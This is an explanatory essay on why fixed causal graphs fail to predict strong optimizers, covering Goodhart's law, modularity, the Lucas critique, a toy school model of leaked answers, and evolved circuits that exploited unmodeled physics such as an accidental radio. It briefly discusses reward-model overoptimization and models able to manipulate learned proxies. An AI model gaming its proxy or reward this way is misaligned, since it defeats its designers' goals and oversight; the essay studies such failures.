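# Limits of Fixed Causal Graphs for Modeling Strong Optimizers

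## What does a causal graph of a proxy hold fixed?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the goal it stands for. Schools push up test scores because nobody can measure a pupil's skill directly, and in the 1970s central banks steered the money supply to control inflation. Once people optimize a proxy, it often stops tracking the goal. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. One way to analyse it is with a causal graph, which shows a set of variables, including the proxy and the goal, and draws an arrow from each variable to every other variable it directly affects. An analyst can use the graph to work out which ways of raising the proxy would also raise the goal.

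The calculation is reliable only if the graph is correct and stays correct while someone acts on the system. An optimizer is any process, such as a person, a firm, an evolutionary algorithm or an AI system, that searches for actions that produce a high value of some quantity. A weak optimizer mostly picks among actions that the graph's author had in mind, but a strong one may find an action that works through a variable the author never listed, creates a new link, changes how one variable responds to another, or makes an effect feed back on its own cause. Understanding what goes wrong in each case requires knowing what the graph treats as constant.

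### Variables, mechanisms and arrows

A causal graph depicts a structural causal model (SCM), a formalism that machine learning researchers mostly take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An SCM is a set of variables, each with an equation, or mechanism, that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term covers all the influences that the modeler chose not to list. Beretta (2026) stresses in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* that these equations are assignments, which run from right to left and are written with := to distinguish them from ordinary equalities. For example, rain wets the ground, but soaking the ground with a hose does not make clouds (Lange and Kording, 2025, *Causality in the human niche*).

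A model of a school with three variables will serve as the running example:

- Teaching: T := U_T
- Skill, the goal: G := T + U_G
- Test score, the proxy: M := G + U_M

All values are measured relative to the average pupil, so 0 is average. The three noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Teaching then has variance 1, skill has variance 2 and the score has variance 3. U_G can be thought of as talent and U_M as luck on the day. The graph T → G → M is acyclic, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, so the values can be computed in the order T, G, M.

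The graph has no arrow from T to M, so teaching can affect the score only through skill. Among pupils of equal skill, the well taught therefore score no higher on average than the badly taught. Teaching and score are correlated across the school but independent at any given level of skill. An analyst can find every such independence in the graph using a general rule called d-separation, which means checking whether the variables held constant block each path between the two variables of interest. Three patterns of arrows cover every case that can arise along a path.

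Holding the middle variable constant blocks the path in a chain such as T → G → M, and also in a fork, where one variable causes two others. For example, if the pupils take a second test, N := G + U_N, with fresh luck of variance 1, their two scores have a correlation of 2/3, but among pupils of equal skill the correlation is zero. At a collider, where two arrows meet, holding the middle variable constant instead creates a dependence between its causes. Teaching and talent both feed into skill and are independent across the whole school, but among pupils with a skill of exactly 2, those with less teaching must have more talent, because the two add up to 2.

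Inferring arrows from independences is harder. Suppose that extra teaching also cuts into drill for the test, so that M := G − T + U_M. The two effects of teaching on the score now cancel exactly, so teaching and score are independent across the school. The dependence appears only among pupils of equal skill, for whom each extra unit of teaching goes with a score that is lower by 1. Beretta gives this kind of cancellation as the classical counterexample to faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data corresponds to a missing connection in the graph. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but Beretta adds that near-cancellations cause more trouble in finite samples than people used to think.

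Observational data also can't always determine the direction of the arrows. The chain T → G → M, the reversed chain T ← G ← M, and the fork T ← G → M all imply that T and M are independent given G, so no amount of passive observation can distinguish them without further assumptions. Choosing among them requires background knowledge or an experiment.

### Seeing a score and setting a score

Suppose a pupil scores 3. The covariance of skill and score is 2 and the variance of the score is 3, so the best estimate of the pupil's skill is its expected value, (2/3) × 3 = 2. The score is the sum of teaching, talent and luck, which have equal variance, so each contributes an expected 1 of the 3 points, and skill includes only teaching and talent.

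Suppose a teacher writes a 3 into the register without looking at the paper. This is an intervention, written do(M = 3). It replaces the equation for M with M := 3 and leaves the equations for T and G unchanged, so skill is still teaching plus talent, and its mean is still 0. Setting T to 3 instead leaves the equations for G and M unchanged, so the means of both rise to 3.

| What happens | Mean teaching | Mean skill | Mean score |
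|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sees M = 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Someone sets M = 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Someone sets G = 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Someone sets T = 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An optimizer that can do only what the graph represents has three ways to reach a score of 3, and two of them also raise skill. In this small world, a designer could block the third, say by locking the register, and then let the optimizer optimize as hard as it can.

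Much of this depends on the direction of the arrows, as reversing them shows. Suppose the score comes first, with variance 3, and G := (2/3)M + V, where V has variance 2/3. Teaching can be made to depend on skill in the same way. The reversed model fits the school's records exactly as well as the original, with all the same correlations, but in it do(M = 3) raises mean skill to 2. This example is easy to judge because nobody believes that writing down marks teaches algebra. In economics or medicine, the direction of causation is often disputed.

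### Goodhart's law as a set of diagrams

In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls meeting this problem at the Bank of England, where he was asked to estimate the demand for money, an equation relating the money people hold to their incomes and to interest rates. The equation looked stable, which meant that interest rates alone should keep money in check, and the Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending in 1971. In 1972 and 1973, broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart writes that the equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Critics blamed lax policy, but he thinks the new rules encouraged banks to compete for deposits, to the point where some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again.

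Goodhart noticed that in several countries the least reliable monetary measure was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its indicator. At a conference in Australia in 1975, he joked that any pattern economists find in their statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a short text that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the line as a throwaway based on limited observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the worked-out argument in economics that changing the method of control changes the behavior of those being controlled.

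The collapse described in the 1975 sentence can happen in several ways, which a graph can help to separate. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four. Two need no intervention. In one, selecting high scorers also selects lucky ones, so a score of 3 goes with a skill of 2. In the other, selection may reach extreme values where the old relationship no longer applies. A third involves other agents with goals of their own. They call the remaining one causal and draw three diagrams for it, which differ in where a regulator, meaning whoever acts on the system, intervenes.

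In the shared-cause diagram, one variable drives both goal and metric, and the regulator sets that variable. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains general test-taking skills when two tests have been moving together. In the running example, the second test N is the goal and the first test M is the metric. If every pupil's skill is set to 3, both mean scores become 3, and the correlation between the tests drops from 2/3 to zero, because only the independent luck on each test still varies. Raising teaching to 3 for everyone lowers the correlation only to 1/2. The pupils are better off either way, but the metric is less useful for further decisions. Manheim and Garrabrant note that a broken relationship need not mean a worse outcome.

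In the intermediary diagram, a variable lies on the causal path from goal to metric. For example, the answers a pupil writes down could lie between skill and score. A teacher who dictates the answers sets this variable, which raises the score without changing the skill and makes the two independent. In metric manipulation, described earlier, the teacher alters the mark itself. If the teacher alters only some marks, the test is less useful but still gives some information about skill.

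In their other example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many in one area that they slow the wind and invalidate the model. Manheim and Garrabrant say this can happen without uncertainty or any misunderstanding of the relationships, because the regulator's own action causes the effect. Their description fits a model that was accurate before any windmills were built, but a graph with an arrow from the number of windmills to wind speed would have accounted for the slowdown. Their scheme similarly attributes the cobra effect, in which people supposedly responded to a bounty on dead cobras by breeding them, to a cause that the regulator's diagram left out or treated as constant.

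Later work also models the learner. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, a paper for a 2025 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi find that a model that learns on a causal structure without being aware of it will end up with a proxy at odds with the true goal. Besides the goal and proxy, their graphs contain the covariates (the input variables from which the model learns) and, in some cases, hidden variables. They distinguish three structures: an ordinary confounder (a common cause of two variables), a new arrangement they call mirror confounding, and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. The failure they describe happens because the model doesn't know the graph, not because the optimizer's own actions make the graph false. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses no causal graph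 and aims for a formal account that does not depend on any one paradigm.

### Four constants

Every diagram in this family holds fixed the list of variables, the arrows, the mechanisms that nobody has intervened on, and the absence of loops.

A causal graph holds fixed its list of variables. An SCM puts everything unlisted into noise terms, which are usually assumed to be independent of each other. This amounts to assuming that no unlisted variable drives two listed ones. Lange and Kording call the assumption a modeling approximation or "a convenient fiction". It is most reasonable when a specialist has chosen the variables in advance, as a physician does with a drug and a panel of blood tests. A system that learns from video has to form its own variables before it can connect them. In the school example, any influence that was the same for all pupils during data collection, such as the secrecy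 of the test paper, does not show up in the data, so there is no obvious reason to give it a node.

In the standard treatment, an intervention can remove arrows from a causal graph but cannot add them. Under Beretta's definition, a variable can depend on all, some or none of its former causes after an intervention, but not on new ones. Lange and Kording also let an intervention add causes. The two approaches differ less than this suggests, because the modeler must still specify any new arrow, which the original graph does not supply.

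The same logic applies to the ban on loops. Setting a variable from outside only removes the arrows from its causes, and removing arrows cannot create a loop. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) proves that an acyclic model stays acyclic under every such intervention. But if the head of the school starts sending the best teachers to the classes with the lowest scores, M affects T, and describing the result requires a cyclic model.

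Finally, the graph holds the mechanisms fixed, which does more than simplify the model. It assumes that an intervention on one variable leaves the equations of all the others unchanged. This assumption is called modularity, though *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) calls it autonomy and *Interventionist Counterfactuals on Causal Teams* (2019) calls it invariance. In terms of probabilities, the school's records have the distribution p(T) × p(G | T) × p(M | G), with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. Under do(M = 3), the last factor is removed, the score is 3 for everyone, and the first two factors stay the same. The mean skill of 0 in the table comes entirely from those two factors.

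Suppose modularity fails. Pupils find out that the teacher invents the marks, they stop working, and everyone's skill falls by 2. The true mean after the intervention is −2. The model cannot produce this number, even with better estimates of its coefficients, because it has no equation for skill in a school with invented marks. Without modularity, do(M = 3) is not well defined, since it specifies a change to one equation but not what happens to the others. Three equations are enough for all seven ways of setting one or more of the three variables if modularity holds. Otherwise, each of the seven would need its own model, and someone would have to try each intervention to write it. Lange and Kording therefore treat modularity as the foundation of the subject, and note that the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for working out the effects of interventions from observational data, does not exist without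 it.

Modularity also keeps relationships fixed only in the direction from cause to effect. After the school raises teaching to 3 for everybody, the equation M := G + U_M is unchanged, so a pupil of given skill gets the same score on average. But a score of 3, which used to indicate a skill of 2, now indicates a skill of 3, and anyone who keeps the old conversion table will misjudge the pupils. The observed regularity in Goodhart's law is often an inference of this kind, from effect back to cause, and modularity does not imply that it will survive an intervention.

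Critics doubt that the world is modular in the required sense. Lange and Kording cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright for the objection that many real systems can be divided into parts that people find useful and intuitive, but no physically possible intervention changes only one of those parts. For example, a school can't add teaching hours without taking them from something else. The mathematics still holds, but do(T = 3) may describe an intervention that no head teacher can carry out.

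One reply is that such failures always come from leaving a variable out of the graph. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that, strictly speaking, nobody can change a causal diagram by intervening on its nodes. On this view, when an intervention seems to break an arrow or a mechanism, the relationship already depended on a variable missing from the diagram. The idle pupils fit this account, since adding a node for whether pupils trust the marks, with an arrow into skill, would make the model modular again. The argument is hard to fault as a matter of definition, but it requires the person drawing the graph to include every such variable in advance, which here means adding the node for trust before the marks lose their meaning.

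## What can an optimizer change that the graph does not show?

Adding a node for trust is easy once the pupils have stopped trusting the marks. Before that, the school's records give no sign that trust matters, because every pupil in them trusted the marks. An optimizer can create the same problem for the person drawing the graph by using a variable the graph leaves out, adding an arrow, cutting an arrow, or changing the equation behind an arrow that stays in place. Each change makes a different prediction fail, and some of these failures are much easier to notice than others.

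### A new variable: the leaked answers

The head of the school has ten units of effort to put into raising scores. One unit raises mean teaching by 1, a lock protects the register, and nobody can change talent or luck. In the old graph, where M := G + U_M, the head can raise scores only by teaching. Ten units of teaching give a mean skill of 10 and a mean score of 10, so under this graph the scheme's designer has no reason to worry about how hard the head tries.

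But the graph leaves out a variable, L, which measures how much of the answer key a pupil has seen before the test. The true equation has always been M := G + 4L + U_M. Nobody has ever leaked the answers, so L has been 0 for every pupil and the two equations have always given the same scores.

Now suppose one unit of effort can also raise L by 1. If the head spends e units on leaks and the rest on teaching, the mean score is (10 − e) + 4e = 10 + 3e and the mean skill is 10 − e. Each unit moved from teaching to leaking raises the mean score by 3 and lowers the mean skill by 1. These amounts are the same for every unit, so a head who cares only about scores moves all ten. The mean score is then 40 and the mean skill is 0.

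The old graph is still right about the effect of teaching, since ten units would still produce a skill of 10 and a score of 10. But it is wrong about how score relates to skill. It implies that pupils of average skill score about 0, give or take a point of luck, but these pupils score 40. It also implies that while the lock holds, any rise in the mean score comes with an equal rise in skill, which is why the designer let the head optimize freely.

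The published form of this example is the cobra effect. As Manheim and Garrabrant describe it, an agent rewarded for a high metric changes a cause that was "unobserved or constant" in the structure the regulator had considered. The story behind the name may be false. The columnist in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) reports seeing no evidence that the Delhi bounty on cobras ever happened, but accepts a similar story from Hanoi, which the historian Michael Vann found in French colonial archives. The colonial government there paid one cent per rat and asked for the tail as proof. Before the bounty, there were hardly any live rats without tails, so a tail was reliable evidence of a dead rat. Officials then began to notice live rats without tails, because the catchers were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go to breed.

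A designer who knows about L can often deal with it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study a student who divides a fixed budget of effort between studying, cheating on a test and looking up homework answers. The teacher sees only the test and homework scores and chooses how to weight them. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the student cannot improve the scores by shifting effort from intended to unintended activities, the teacher can induce the intended effort with a weighted sum of the scores.

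In the school, no reward based on M alone can favor teaching, because a unit of leaking adds 4 points and a unit of teaching adds 1. But suppose the pupils also take the second test, N := G + U_N, whose answers never leak. If the final mark is M + wN, a unit of teaching adds 1 + w points and a unit of leaking still adds 4, so the head will teach whenever w is greater than 3. A designer who has never thought of L has no reason to weight one test above the other. With equal weights (w = 1), a unit of teaching adds 2 points and a unit of leaking adds 4, so the head leaks. The theorem assumes a complete list of actions, which the old graph doesn't supply.

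The designer can't tell from the scores alone what the graph is missing. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models people who move up and down through a series of tests. The observed feature is the person's true attribute plus improvement effort plus gaming effort. Both kinds of effort raise the feature equally, but gaming is easier and only improvement changes the attribute. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) adds that people often change an observed feature by acting on unobserved features, only some of which affect the real outcome. A mean score of 10 could come from ten units of teaching or from two and a half units of leaked answers. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) proves that any procedure for designing rules that reward improvement has to solve a non-trivial causal inference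 problem. Here that problem includes finding out that L exists and that its coefficient is 4.

### Why no record could have revealed the leak

No analysis of the school's records can solve that problem. If the equation is M := G + cL + U_M, with an unknown coefficient c, then every value of c fits the records equally well, because L is 0 for every pupil and so cL is always 0. Regression would estimate c by dividing the covariance of L and M by the variance of L, and both are 0. Tests of independence don't help either. A constant is independent of everything, so a method that assumes faithfulness will conclude that there is no arrow from L to M. In practice, the records wouldn't have a column for L.

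Epidemiologists call the missing condition positivity. To estimate what would happen if everyone took some action, they average the outcomes of the people who did take it, within each group of similar people. If nobody in a group could have taken the action, there is nothing to average. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) calls this a deterministic violation and distinguishes it from a stochastic one, where the action is possible but happens not to occur in the sample. More data can remove only the stochastic kind. If one pupil in a thousand had seen the answers, a school of 100 pupils would contain no such pupil about nine times in ten, but a record of 10,000 pupils would almost certainly contain some. If no pupil could have seen them, even a million records would contain none.

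Zivich and colleagues list several ways around a deterministic violation, such as studying only the people who could have taken the action, asking a different question, or assuming a mathematical form for the relationship. They point out that the alternative questions are informative only if the condition holds for at least some group. Otherwise the data identify only what happens when everyone carries on as before. No group in the school has seen the answers, so its records identify only the mean score without leaks. Assuming a mathematical form doesn't help much either, because the records contain no variation in access to the answers from which to estimate a slope.

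Checking assumptions against the data can also mislead analysts, because an independence that holds perfectly in the old data may fail under a new policy. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) contains an example in which a hidden factor and a treatment never occur together in the observed data. The factor looks irrelevant to the outcome in that data, but it matters once an intervention brings the two together.

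The difficulty arises mainly because the cause is constant. An unobserved cause that varies is less of a problem. Suppose one pupil in ten had always had an L of 1 and nobody had recorded it. The leak would then have added 4² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.44 to the variance of the score, raising it from 3 to 4.44, and some pupils would have scored four points more than their skill explained. An analyst could see that something else was affecting the scores without knowing what it was. When L is the same for everyone, the analyst sees nothing unusual in the scores.

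*Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) makes the same point about disease. When everyone in a population is equally exposed to a necessary cause, the usual studies fail to detect it and find only what makes some people more susceptible. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease. Rose's remedy was to compare populations, or periods, with different levels of exposure. This would also work for the school, but only if someone has already used the route somewhere. A designer who knows that answers have leaked at another school can add L to the graph, and can estimate its coefficient if that school kept good records.

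### Routes that existed and routes that someone builds

The coefficient on L was already 4 before the head leaked the answers, and the head changed only the value of L. Other routes don't work until the optimizer makes them work. Suppose the school holds its test on computers that show pupils only the questions, so a file of leaked answers is useless to them. If the head then pays for a program that displays the file on the pupils' screens, the coefficient on L rises from 0 to 4.

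Whether the route from leaked answers to scores already exists or the head has yet to build it, the pupils' mean score is 40, their mean skill is 0, and the records show nothing in advance. The difference matters to a designer who runs experiments before letting the head act. If the route already exists, the designer can give the answers to a few pupils and see their scores jump. If the head has yet to build it, the same experiment finds no effect, and the designer wrongly concludes that leaked answers are harmless. Guarding the answers closes the route in both cases, but a designer who trusts the experiment won't guard them.

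One can describe the second case as a larger version of the first. Let P be 1 if the program is installed and 0 if not, and write M := G + 4PL + U_M. This equation was true all along, as the argument that nobody can really change a causal diagram would suggest. Here a built route is one that needs several variables to change together, since changing only L or only P leaves M unchanged. Tests that vary one thing at a time will miss it, and testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten variables that can be on or off allow 10 single changes, 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all.

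### New arrows, cut arrows and altered equations

The other three kinds of change need no new variable. The table shows the leak and an example of each of these, all with ten units of effort.

| Change | Equation before | Equation after | Old prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New variable L | M := G + U_M | M := G + 4L + U_M | Mean M equals mean G | Mean M is 40, mean G is 0 |
| New arrow T → M | M := G + U_M | M := G + T + U_M | T = 10 gives a mean M of 10 | Mean M is 20, mean G is 10 |
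| Cut arrow G → M | M := G + U_M | M := 10 + U_M | Raising T raises M | Mean M is 10 whatever T is |
| Altered mechanism | G := T + U_G | G := 0.4T + U_G | T = 10 gives a mean G of 10 | Mean G is 4 |

In the second row, teachers have started to use their lessons to practice the test's question formats as well. Each unit of teaching now adds a point to the score directly, in addition to the point it adds through skill. Contrary to the graph, teaching and score are therefore no longer independent among pupils of equal skill. Across the whole school, the variance of M is now 6 and its covariance with G is 3, so a pupil who scores 3 has an expected skill of 1.5 instead of 2. This failure is fairly easy to catch, because the graph already contains both variables that the new arrow connects. If the pupils also take the second test and nobody drills them for it, the gap between the two scores grows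 by 1 for each unit of teaching, whereas before it was unrelated to teaching. A new arrow from the score back to teaching would create a feedback loop, which raises separate problems.

In the third row, teachers dictate the answers during the test, as in the intermediary diagram. Standard theory handles this kind of change best because, as *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013) explains, an intervention itself cuts arrows in this way. The old graph correctly predicts that skill won't change. The designer's mistake was to think that locking the register made it impossible to set M. The single arrow G → M stands for a chain of steps, in which a pupil recalls something, writes it down, and has it marked and entered in the register. The lock protects only the last step. While the dictation continues, a head who returns to honest teaching will see no gain in the scores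 from doing so.

In the fourth row, every arrow stays in place, but the effect of teaching on skill shrinks. Each unit of teaching used to add one point of skill because pupils also did their homework. When the school announces that only the test counts, they stop doing homework, and each unit adds only 0.4 points. Teaching and score are still independent given skill, so checking the graph's independences does not reveal that the old effect size is wrong.

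### The Lucas critique

The Lucas critique concerns this last kind of failure. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas described how his colleagues compared policies. They wrote next year's economy as a function of this year's economy, the government's policy, random shocks, and a set of fixed numbers θ estimated from past data, then ran the equations under each policy. This method requires θ to be the same under every policy. But θ summarizes decisions by households and firms, which depend on what they expect the government to do. If the government adopts a new rule, people adjust their decisions to do what is now best for them, and θ changes. Lucas therefore replaced the fixed θ with θ(λ), where λ stands for the policy rule.

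His clearest example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had treated each change in the credit as permanent. Suppose a credit cuts the price of a machine by $1, the cost of capital is 14 percent, and the machine depreciates by 15 percent a year. If everyone expects the credit to last, a buyer saves $1 now, which is worth $1.14 a year later. But other buyers will get the credit next year too, so the remaining 85 percent of the machine will be worth 85 cents less. The net benefit is 29 cents.

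If the credit instead comes on for one year at a time, with an average gap of five years, the remaining machine keeps its value and the buyer gains the full $1.14. In years without the credit, the one-in-five chance that it will return the next year costs anyone who buys a machine an expected 17 cents, so firms put off buying. Switching the credit on is therefore worth $1.31 rather than 29 cents, and its effect on the desired stock of equipment is about 4.5 times what the estimates for a permanent credit imply. In the most extreme case Lucas considers, the ratio is about 7. The graph has the same arrow from credit to investment in all these cases.

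The critique also applies to the supposed trade-off between inflation and output. In Lucas's model, output rises above its trend only when prices rise faster than people expected. If inflation has averaged 2 percent and each unexpected point of inflation adds half a percent to output, the data will show a stable relationship in which extra output is 0.5 × (inflation − 2). An official who relies on this equation and aims for 6 percent inflation will expect 2 percent more output. Once people expect 6 percent inflation, the equation becomes 0.5 × (inflation − 6), and the extra output disappears.

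Lucas thought economists could still predict the effects of a rule that the government announces and people understand, because they could estimate how θ depends on λ. He thought no conceivable model could do this for arbitrary, unannounced decisions. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) argues that he overstated the difficulty. It treats the critique as an ordinary problem of estimating parameters when policy both affects the economy and reacts to it, much like separating supply from demand using only prices and quantities.

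Another defense is that the old estimates still hold after a small change in policy, until people notice it. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) accepts that the critique limits its own method, but cites earlier work by Eric Leeper, Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, who argued that people take a long time to notice a modest enough change. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) says the estimates hold if people see the intervention as a disturbance within a stable regime, but may fail if people see a new regime and change their own rules of behavior.

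Neither defense is much help to someone who plans to optimize a proxy hard. A central bank that moves interest rates by a quarter of a point may not change how people react, but a school that ties every teacher's pay to one test will. In one of Lucas's examples, people start spending a larger share of their after-tax income as soon as a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge.

### Why stronger search makes omissions matter more

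Every causal graph leaves things out, usually without harm. A toy model, not fitted to data, illustrates how the harm depends on the optimizer. Teaching, the route on the graph, adds 1 point to the score per unit of effort. The routes that the graph omits raise the score without improving skill. The number of points each adds per unit of effort is drawn at random from an exponential distribution with mean 0.5, so on average an omitted route raises the score half as much as teaching does. The optimizer tries n omitted routes, then spends its ten units of effort on whichever route, including teaching, adds the most points per unit.

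An unlisted route yields more than 1 with probability e^(−2), or about 0.135. The chance that at least one of n independent routes does is 1 − (1 − e^(−2))^n.

| Unlisted routes tried | Chance that one beats teaching | Mean score | Mean skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 10.7 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 15.1 | 2.3 |
| 50 | above 0.99 | 22.5 | below 0.01 |

The graph is equally incomplete in every row, and the typical unlisted route is equally poor. But the optimizer uses only the best route it finds, so testing the scheme with a weaker optimizer can be misleading. An optimizer that tries one unlisted route still chooses teaching 86 times out of 100, while one that tries fifty does so less than once in a thousand. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general pattern, in which a proxy appears to work under weak optimization but fails when the optimization becomes strong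 enough to reach a different domain.

The same concern limits extrapolation from experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) fitted curves to what happens when a language model optimizes a learned proxy for quality. The models of the time were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the paper notes that its curves may not hold for models that can.

The result also depends on the shape of the distribution. If no unlisted route could yield more than 0.9, the optimizer would teach no matter how many it tried. If very large payoffs were more common than the exponential distribution allows, it would need fewer tries to find a better route. Extremes matter in a similar way even when the optimizer finds no new route. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a fixed model, M = G + noise. When the noise is normally distributed,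 Goodhart's law is very weak. When the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than G's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, M and G are negatively correlated among the highest values of M.

The toy model makes two further assumptions that favor the pessimist. It treats the unlisted routes as independent, but ten ways of getting the answer key all depend on the same key, and the designer can close them all by writing a new test on the morning of the exam. It also assumes that no unlisted route teaches the pupils anything, though a real search might find a better textbook.

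## Where have optimizers found routes that their designers' models left out?

An early case from the 1990s resembles the example of the better textbook. A search found a route that nobody had included in the causal graph, and the route served both the goal and the score. The experimenter then analyzed the result cell by cell, so the evidence about how it worked is unusually good.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

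Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex describes using an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). This kind of algorithm makes random changes to a population of candidate designs, favors the ones that score best, and repeats.

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, whose wiring and logic a computer can rewrite. Thompson used a corner of 10 × 10 cells. Each cell computes a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbors and passes the result on. A string of 1,800 bits determines which neighbors feed each cell and which function it computes. Thompson wanted a circuit that would tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

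Engineers who program these chips rely on a causal graph, though they may not call it that. Its variables are the cells' outputs, each either 0 or 1, its arrows are the wires, and its mechanisms are the logical functions. In this graph, two cells with no chain of wires between them cannot affect each other, and temperature does not appear. Engineers keep the graph accurate by following design rules, such as using a clock signal to keep the cells in step. Thompson deliberately dropped these rules, hoping that the search would depart from this standard description of the chip, and it did.

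Thompson also supplied no timing parts. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, so even a line of 32 cells would delay it by less than 160 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts about 100,000 nanoseconds. He reports that many people thought the task was impossible.

The algorithm kept a population of 50 bit strings. A computer configured the chip with each string, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the string on the difference between the chip's average output for the two tones. The algorithm ran 250,000 trials over 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. There were about 10^542 possible strings.

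Thompson had to close one unwanted route. The device that averaged the output responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a circuit that copied its input to its output could earn a small positive score, and the search got stuck there. In a causal graph, this route is an arrow from the tone to the score that bypasses the circuit's ability to tell tones apart. Thompson removed it by adding two calibration constants that gave such circuits a score of zero.

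After 220 generations, the best circuit was still more or less copying its input. By generation 3,500 its output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes were gone by around generation 4,100. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and kept each one constant if performance did not suffer. This left 32 cells that he could not hold constant without harming the circuit. Some of them had no wired path to the output. One computed a result that went to no other cell, yet holding that result constant severely degraded the circuit.

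Thompson suggests that these cells affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Like the arrow from teaching to score in the school example, this is a new arrow between two variables already in the graph. The mechanisms were different too, because the cells behaved as the analog amplifiers they physically are and not as logic gates.

Temperature was the missing variable. The circuit's only time reference was the physical behavior of its own components, which varies with temperature. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree range it had experienced during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the two tones was no longer steady.

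The score and the goal rose together here, so this is not an example of Goodhart's law. The old graph failed to predict where the circuit would keep working. The best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score when it was moved to another part of the chip, although all the cells are nominally identical and the move should have made no difference. Another circuit in the final population came within 0.1 percent of perfect at the new position, and 100 more generations restored full performance. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This is Rose's remedy of varying what had been constant. Thompson warned that it might not work, since nobody can test every combination of conditions.

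### An oscillator that was a radio

Thompson's colleagues later ran a similar search that missed its goal. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes their attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal by itself. Layzell built a board with ten transistors and a grid of programmable switches that could connect them in any arrangement. The circuit was supposed to produce a steady 25 kHz signal without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing.

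The implicit graph was a chain in which the wiring determines how the transistors behave, their behavior determines the output signal, and the signal determines the score. For signals above 60 Hz the score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the signal's amplitude, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among 20 samples, and k is a constant. A steady signal at 20 kHz earns 80 percent of the maximum for frequency. If the samples wander between 20 and 25 kHz, the ratio f_min / f_max costs the circuit a further fifth. The lone a at the front rewards any strong signal, even noise. Layzell added it because transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance, and a search with no early successes to build on goes nowhere.

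Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, with a frequency within 1 percent of the target. But some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. On the oscilloscope, their signals were weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, and that the waves were stable enough over the 2 milliseconds of sampling for the circuits to score well. The copper tracks on the circuit board were acting as an aerial.

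The radio waves are a new variable, like the leaked answers. They were always in the room, but they could not affect the score until a circuit combined the tracks, an open switch with very high resistance, and enough amplification. The optimizer had to build this route, just as the program that displayed the answer file on the pupils' screens had to be built. The output can be written as O + A × R, where O is the circuit's own oscillation, R is the radio signal, and A is 1 if the circuit has a working aerial and 0 otherwise. Anyone who tested the effect of R on an ordinary circuit, where A is 0, would have found none.

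The score made this failure easier because it rewarded noise and measured steadiness over a window of 2 milliseconds. A longer window would probably have revealed the radios, because their frequency drifted. They were in fact found by looking at the oscilloscope.

In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope meant to measure them was plugged in, because current was flowing to ground through it. Some successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30 percent.

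Whether a simulation worked depended on what Layzell's team already knew about the circuit. Once they understood the role of the oscilloscope, they added it to a simulation as a resistor, and the simulated circuit worked. When they simulated a typical oscillator, they included all the stray capacitance they expected the hardware to have, but the simulated circuit did not oscillate. They never worked out exactly how the real circuit oscillated.

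### The corset

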